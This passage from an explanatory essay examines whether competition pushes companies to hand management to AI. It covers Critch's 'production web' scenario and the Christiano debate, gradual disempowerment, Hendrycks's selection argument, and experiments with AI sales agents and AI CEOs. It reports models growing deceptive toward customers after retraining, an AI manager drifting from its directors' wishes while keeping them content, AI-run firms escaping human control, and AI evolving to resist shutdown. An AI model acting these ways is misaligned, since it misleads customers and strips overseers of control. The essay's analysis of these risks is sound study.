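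El and Zou describe the general pattern as a race to the bottom, in which companies gain at society's expense. The models in their sales experiment were instructed to stay truthful, so the results support the idea that training on customers' choices can increase deception without anyone asking for it. The experiment does not show that companies must lie to compete. Even if every misleading pitch by the second Llama model had won a sale, a company that discarded them all would have lost at most 2.6 of the 5.9 points gained. The loss could be larger if vague exaggeration that the checker let through also helped sales.

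The simulated buyers also never received the product. A customer who expected silicone and got something else might return it, leave a bad review or buy from a competitor next time. The experiment left out these consequences, so it can't show whether a company that trained its model this way would be short-sighted or would simply profit at its customers' expense.

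## Companies whose management is handed over to AI

In the pricing and vending experiments, people could read what the AI systems did and end the test at any time. Some researchers fear that competition will push companies to hand over so much of their management to AI that nobody can check or stop it any more. In this extreme version of the selection claim, firms that keep people in charge close, and the firms that remain stop serving anyone, including their own shareholders.

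### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) imagines technology companies selling software that recommends more profitable business decisions. Managers discover that it can do almost all of their work, and companies that rely heavily on it negotiate faster and handle more deals. Automated companies in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, until their network, which Critch calls a "production web", needs nothing from outside.

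At first people do well, with generous retirement packages and very cheap goods. The low prices make it hard to prove in court that the companies are harming anyone. Worried directors cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time the answer is clear, the companies are too well defended and too necessary to shut down, and they gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

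Critch retells the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks automating instead of being bypassed, and it ends the same way each time. "Robust agent-agnostic process" is his term for a process that reaches the same result whichever company or person carries out each step. If he is right, fixing one company's AI would not be enough, because its competitors would continue the process.

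| Step | Does it need competition? | Does it need AI with the wrong goals? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Firms adopt AI management because it raises profits | No, a monopolist would adopt it too | No |
| 2. Firms that keep slower human decisions lose business | Yes | No |
| 3. Automated firms trade mostly with one another | Partly, since speed makes them better partners | No |
| 4. Boards and owners stop steering | Yes, if they stop in order to keep up with rivals | Disputed |
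| 5. Output stops serving people | Competition alone is not enough | Disputed |

The second step depends on how much slower the human-run firms are, since real firms can trail their rivals for years without closing.

### Would the owners lose out?

In the discussion below Critch's post, Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what the people they work for want), challenged the last two steps. He asked why any of these companies would aim to maximise production. He argued that a company whose AI served its shareholders could be just as automated, trade in the same network and produce just as efficiently. It would differ only in what it did with the proceeds. If food ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure food as other companies' systems worked to secure electricity.

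Serving the owners does cost something, because a company can't reinvest the money they spend. Christiano thinks the cost is very small. Suppose all owners earn the same return, and on average they save 99% of their income. By the time the whole economy has grown by a factor G, the wealth of an owner who saves a share s of income has grown by

G^(s / 0.99).

The table applies this to an economy that has become 10,000 times larger.

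| Share of income the owner saves | Growth in the owner's wealth | Share of the economy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,893 times | 69% |
| 90% | 4,329 times | 43% |
| 75% | 1,072 times | 11% |
| 50% | 105 times | 1% |

Christiano put the loss of share in the 95% case at about half, but on these assumptions it is less than a third. The less patient owner's share eventually shrinks towards zero, as in Blume and Easley's theorem, but very slowly if that owner saves nearly as much as the others.

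Critch replied that boards would give up control to save time. In his account, the AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that its decisions are what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without meetings, even if it warns that its decisions will then suit the directors less well. Every board would prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but they fail to agree on this, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The boards are in a prisoner's dilemma, much like the firms that automate jobs in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model.

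Christiano answered that an AI that keeps directors happy day to day while drifting away from what they really want is a textbook case of misalignment. A loyal one would tell the board where things were heading and help it reach an agreement with the others.

Critch also described how the change could spread between countries. Suppose two cultures both care about human values, but a group within the first puts output ahead of everything else. That group's companies grow faster than others, but too gradually to alarm anyone, and the first culture pulls ahead. The second then tolerates a similar group to keep up. Critch added that groups with one simple aim may cooperate more easily than groups with many. Christiano asked why the first group would grow faster, since people who care about human welfare can invest just as heavily. He also doubted that firms focused on output in rival countries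 would help one another, because a firm that gave away its know-how would lose to one that charged for it.

Christiano is more convincing about the ending, because Critch never identifies a decision at which an AI loyal to shareholders would choose to ruin them, and his scenario needs firms focused on output to compete fiercely and cooperate closely at the same time. Critch is more convincing about the meetings. In the table, serving owners slows growth only slightly, but a slow company can lose the whole sale. If buyers take the first acceptable offer and automated suppliers answer within a minute, a supplier whose board needs a day to approve each price sells nothing. The board could set limits in advance and review decisions afterwards, which would be much faster, but it would then discover some mistakes too late.

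Critch and another participant agreed that Critch's story would stop being plausible if either failed bargaining or misaligned AI became a much less severe problem. They disagreed mainly about which problem researchers should work on.

Carl Shulman, who also took part, thought the bargaining would probably succeed. He argued that only a few governments would need to agree, that they already regulate companies over much smaller dangers, and that honest AI advisers would warn political leaders that they would die too. Critch still put the chance of a fatal race between cultures this century at 10% or more.

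### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to culture and government. Wages make up about 60% of US output and consumer spending about 70%, so companies have to employ people and sell them what they want. If AI did the work, both needs would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind, possibly until they can't compete at all.

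They also point to pressures that have little to do with the speed of decisions. A company can copy a trained AI system at the cost of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay social security contributions and follow safety rules for people but face few equivalent costs for AI. People may also stop learning a skill once they expect AI to take it over, which makes the takeover more likely. (Rohde's argument about trainees describes the same loop within a single firm.)

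In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people grow richer but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The owner in the table who saves 50% could suffer either. That owner becomes 105 times richer, which is plenty if prices stay the same. But if the price of land rises 10,000-fold along with the economy, the owner can afford only about 1% as much land as before. Christiano's calculation is therefore less reassuring for things whose supply is fixed.

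In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI-risk researcher Tom Davidson replies that income no longer paid as wages would go to the owners of capital, who are people. An owner could compete without giving up ownership by letting a loyal AI make as much money as possible without oversight, then collecting the profit. Davidson expects wealth to concentrate among a few people, which would be bad for everyone else. But he guesses that a future in which AI is loyal and every human still loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

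Kulveit answered that people may have no say over income that someone else collects in their name. For example, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects Britain's taxes, but the king can't spend the money as he likes. Another reader objected that kings lost that power through war and revolution, not gradual drift. Shareholders also have votes and can sue, though these rights protect them only while a state enforces them. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, concedes that AI loyal to its designers might be enough to help them escape such traps, but he still expects races to the bottom to be hard to avoid because competition operates on so many levels.

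Davidson also developed a version of the argument that he found more convincing than he had expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of others adapt their systems for particular uses. Customers come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks. People who object use less AI and start fewer AI companies, so they control less and less. They fall behind because they avoid the most profitable tools, unlike the investors in the savings table, who use the same tools as everyone else.

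In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and his co-authors for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, and in which feedback only makes things worse. Jedlička expects people to organise against the change, perhaps before the technology arrives, because they respond to what they believe is coming. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers' fear of a collapse causes one. His historical cases are illustrations rather than forecasts, so they leave open whether the opposition would be strong enough to prevent the disaster.

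### Which AI systems companies would choose

Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition would also make the AI systems themselves more selfish. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI has more options, so it will generally do better and other companies will copy it. Natural selection requires only variation, inheritance and differences in success, and Hendrycks thinks AI products will have all three.

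Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI may meet those minimal conditions but compare its development to the breeding of domestic animals. Companies can choose obedient software, much as breeders chose docile dogs. Engineers also redesign AI systems in large, planned steps and borrow ideas from competitors, which weakens the comparison with evolution in the wild. They do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could become as ruthless as wild species, and very dangerous.

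According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, biologists warned in *PNAS* on 20 April 2026 that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. The NESS (2026) explains that they distinguish systems that people breed from systems that evolve on their own. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on doing so. He still supports a ban on releasing AI agents that can copy themselves.

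Boudry's point is weaker for companies that retrain their models on whatever sells. In El and Zou's experiments, this kind of retraining made some models slightly more deceptive. Domestication also protects the owner more than the neighbours. People breed guard dogs to be obedient at home and aggressive towards strangers, and a company could prefer an AI that is honest with its directors and misleads its customers. But Hendrycks assumes that looser rules bring better results, and in Vending-Bench Arena the models that broke the most rules did not consistently earn more.

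### How far ahead an AI manager would look

Two things that make human executives short-sighted would not apply directly to an AI manager. It has no shares to sell, which removes the motive in Stein's model, and no career to protect. Boudry argues that current AI systems have no drive for self-preservation, but Hendrycks expects competition to favour systems that avoid being switched off.

An AI manager could still face the same short-term pressures through the way people train and evaluate it. An owner who judges it on quarterly profit gives it a reason to cut research, whether or not it fears dismissal. Its developer may also want customers to renew their contracts every year, and could train it to produce results that look good by the renewal date.

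Many planning systems also look only a fixed number of years ahead, which affects their choices differently from a high discount rate. The rating agency in the earlier example stayed honest because its future earnings were worth 125, more than the 40 it could gain by inflating its ratings. A manager that planned only five years ahead would count just 39.9 of the 125, so it would inflate the ratings. The owner can correct this by adding an estimate of the company's value at the end of the plan, but the quality of the decision then depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

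An owner who instructs an AI manager to be patient, as Keppo and his co-authors did with pricing models, could delete that instruction a minute later at almost no cost. Dismissing a human chief executive requires a search for a successor, often a large payment and some public embarrassment, which gives a long-term plan a little protection. An AI manager might therefore be more patient than a person under a patient owner, but abandon long-term plans faster when the owner loses patience. To make a lasting commitment, the company would need something outside the software, such as a controlling foundation or a contract that is expensive to break.

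### An industry in which AI chooses every strategy

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (2026), in the journal *Strategy Science*, uses a mathematical model to examine what would happen if every firm in an industry let AI choose its strategy. Each firm's AI has a catalogue of possible business models, which may contain billions. It predicts how each would perform over a limited number of years, picks one and learns from the result, but never sees what the others would have earned. The AI aims to maximise the firm's market value and has no instruction to favour the short term.

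The firms avoid a destructive price war, and their profits can stay high. Each AI eventually predicts the results of its own choices almost perfectly, so it has no reason to change strategy. It mostly stops trying new ones long before it has tried everything in the catalogue. If it misjudged a better option at the start, it never tries that option and so never corrects the mistake.

Suppose a firm earns 10 a year. Its AI estimates that another business model has a 20% chance of earning 14 and an 80% chance of earning 6.5, or 8 on average. A one-year trial therefore costs 2 in expected earnings. If the trial succeeds, the firm gains 4 a year from then on. At an 8% discount rate, the chance of that gain is worth 0.2 × 4 / 0.08 = 10, far more than the trial costs. An AI that plans only three years ahead, including the trial year, counts just 1.4 of that 10 and rejects the trial. Planning further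 ahead does not help if the AI initially puts the chance of success at 2%, because the trial then looks unprofitable over any horizon, even if the other model really would earn 14.

In the model, a human manager can restart the search by adding a new idea to the catalogue, but managers have little reason to do so when profits are already high. Arrow's monopolist had a weak incentive to invent for a similar reason. The firms lose potential value because their managers are comfortable rather than because they face competitive pressure, which is the opposite of what the usual argument about competition predicts. The paper acknowledges that the same thing can happen in companies run without AI. The result also depends on the AI learning only from strategies its own firm has tried, whereas a real system could learn from a competitor's success.

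### The AI chief executive that lost its job

Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) describes an experiment, run from February to July 2024, that compared an AI chief executive with human ones. The 344 participants played a game based on the car industry, in which each round represented a year. Players had to raise the company's market value for as long as they could without a simulated board dismissing them. The AI player was GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model.

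In *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*, a Harvard Business Review article, Mudassir and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4o with the two best students and two senior bank executives in a business simulation. GPT-4o did better on nearly every measure and overtook the best student's market share and profitability three rounds ahead. But the board dismissed it sooner than the students, who had avoided rigid contracts, kept inventories low and expanded cautiously. GPT-4o had pursued growth until a shock like the Covid-19 pandemic hit the market. Hamza Mudassir said it was "not very good at handling abrupt changes", according to Entrepreneur.

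Mudassir and his co-authors blame a "short-term optimization mindset", but the executives made the same mistake as the AI and also lost their jobs sooner than the students. Overconfidence about risk explains the result at least as well. Dutta and Radner's profit-maximising firms also fail without being short-sighted. The comparison favoured the students, because the researchers picked the two most successful from a large group. Mudassir's own company designed the game. AI has also improved so much since 2024 that the result is weak evidence about current systems.

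### How much management firms have handed over

Most companies are still a long way from the production web. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* reports no known case of an AI system that runs a company's strategy from start to finish. Instead, companies use language models to help draft proposals, and older forecasting and optimisation software to help compare them. Some firms have given AI a larger role in narrow decisions such as pricing, and Andon Labs has let AI agents manage a few small shops.

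In October 2025 Kazakhstan's national wealth fund made an AI system called SKAI a voting director, according to *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, an article on the website of the business school INSEAD. Competition probably didn't drive the appointment, since no rival can put a state fund out of business. The same article cites a poll of 500 chief executives in which 94% thought AI could give better advice than at least one of their directors. This shows openness to AI advice, which is a much smaller step than letting AI make decisions.

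The law in many places would not allow a company to replace its whole board with AI. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. British law requires at least one director to be a natural person and expects directors to exercise independent judgement. Directors in Delaware can delegate daily decisions and rely in good faith on officers and expert advisers, but they must still oversee the company. If they make no good-faith effort to monitor its main risks, shareholders can sue them, although such cases are hard to win.

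A board that told its AI to stop reporting, as in Critch's story, would therefore take a legal risk. The duty also partly substitutes for the agreement that Critch's boards fail to reach, because it applies to all companies incorporated in the same place. But directors owe these duties mainly to the company and its shareholders, so a board could meet them while its AI harmed everyone else. Companies can also choose where to incorporate. In one version of Critch's story, countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and boom, and stricter countries must relax their rules or fall behind.
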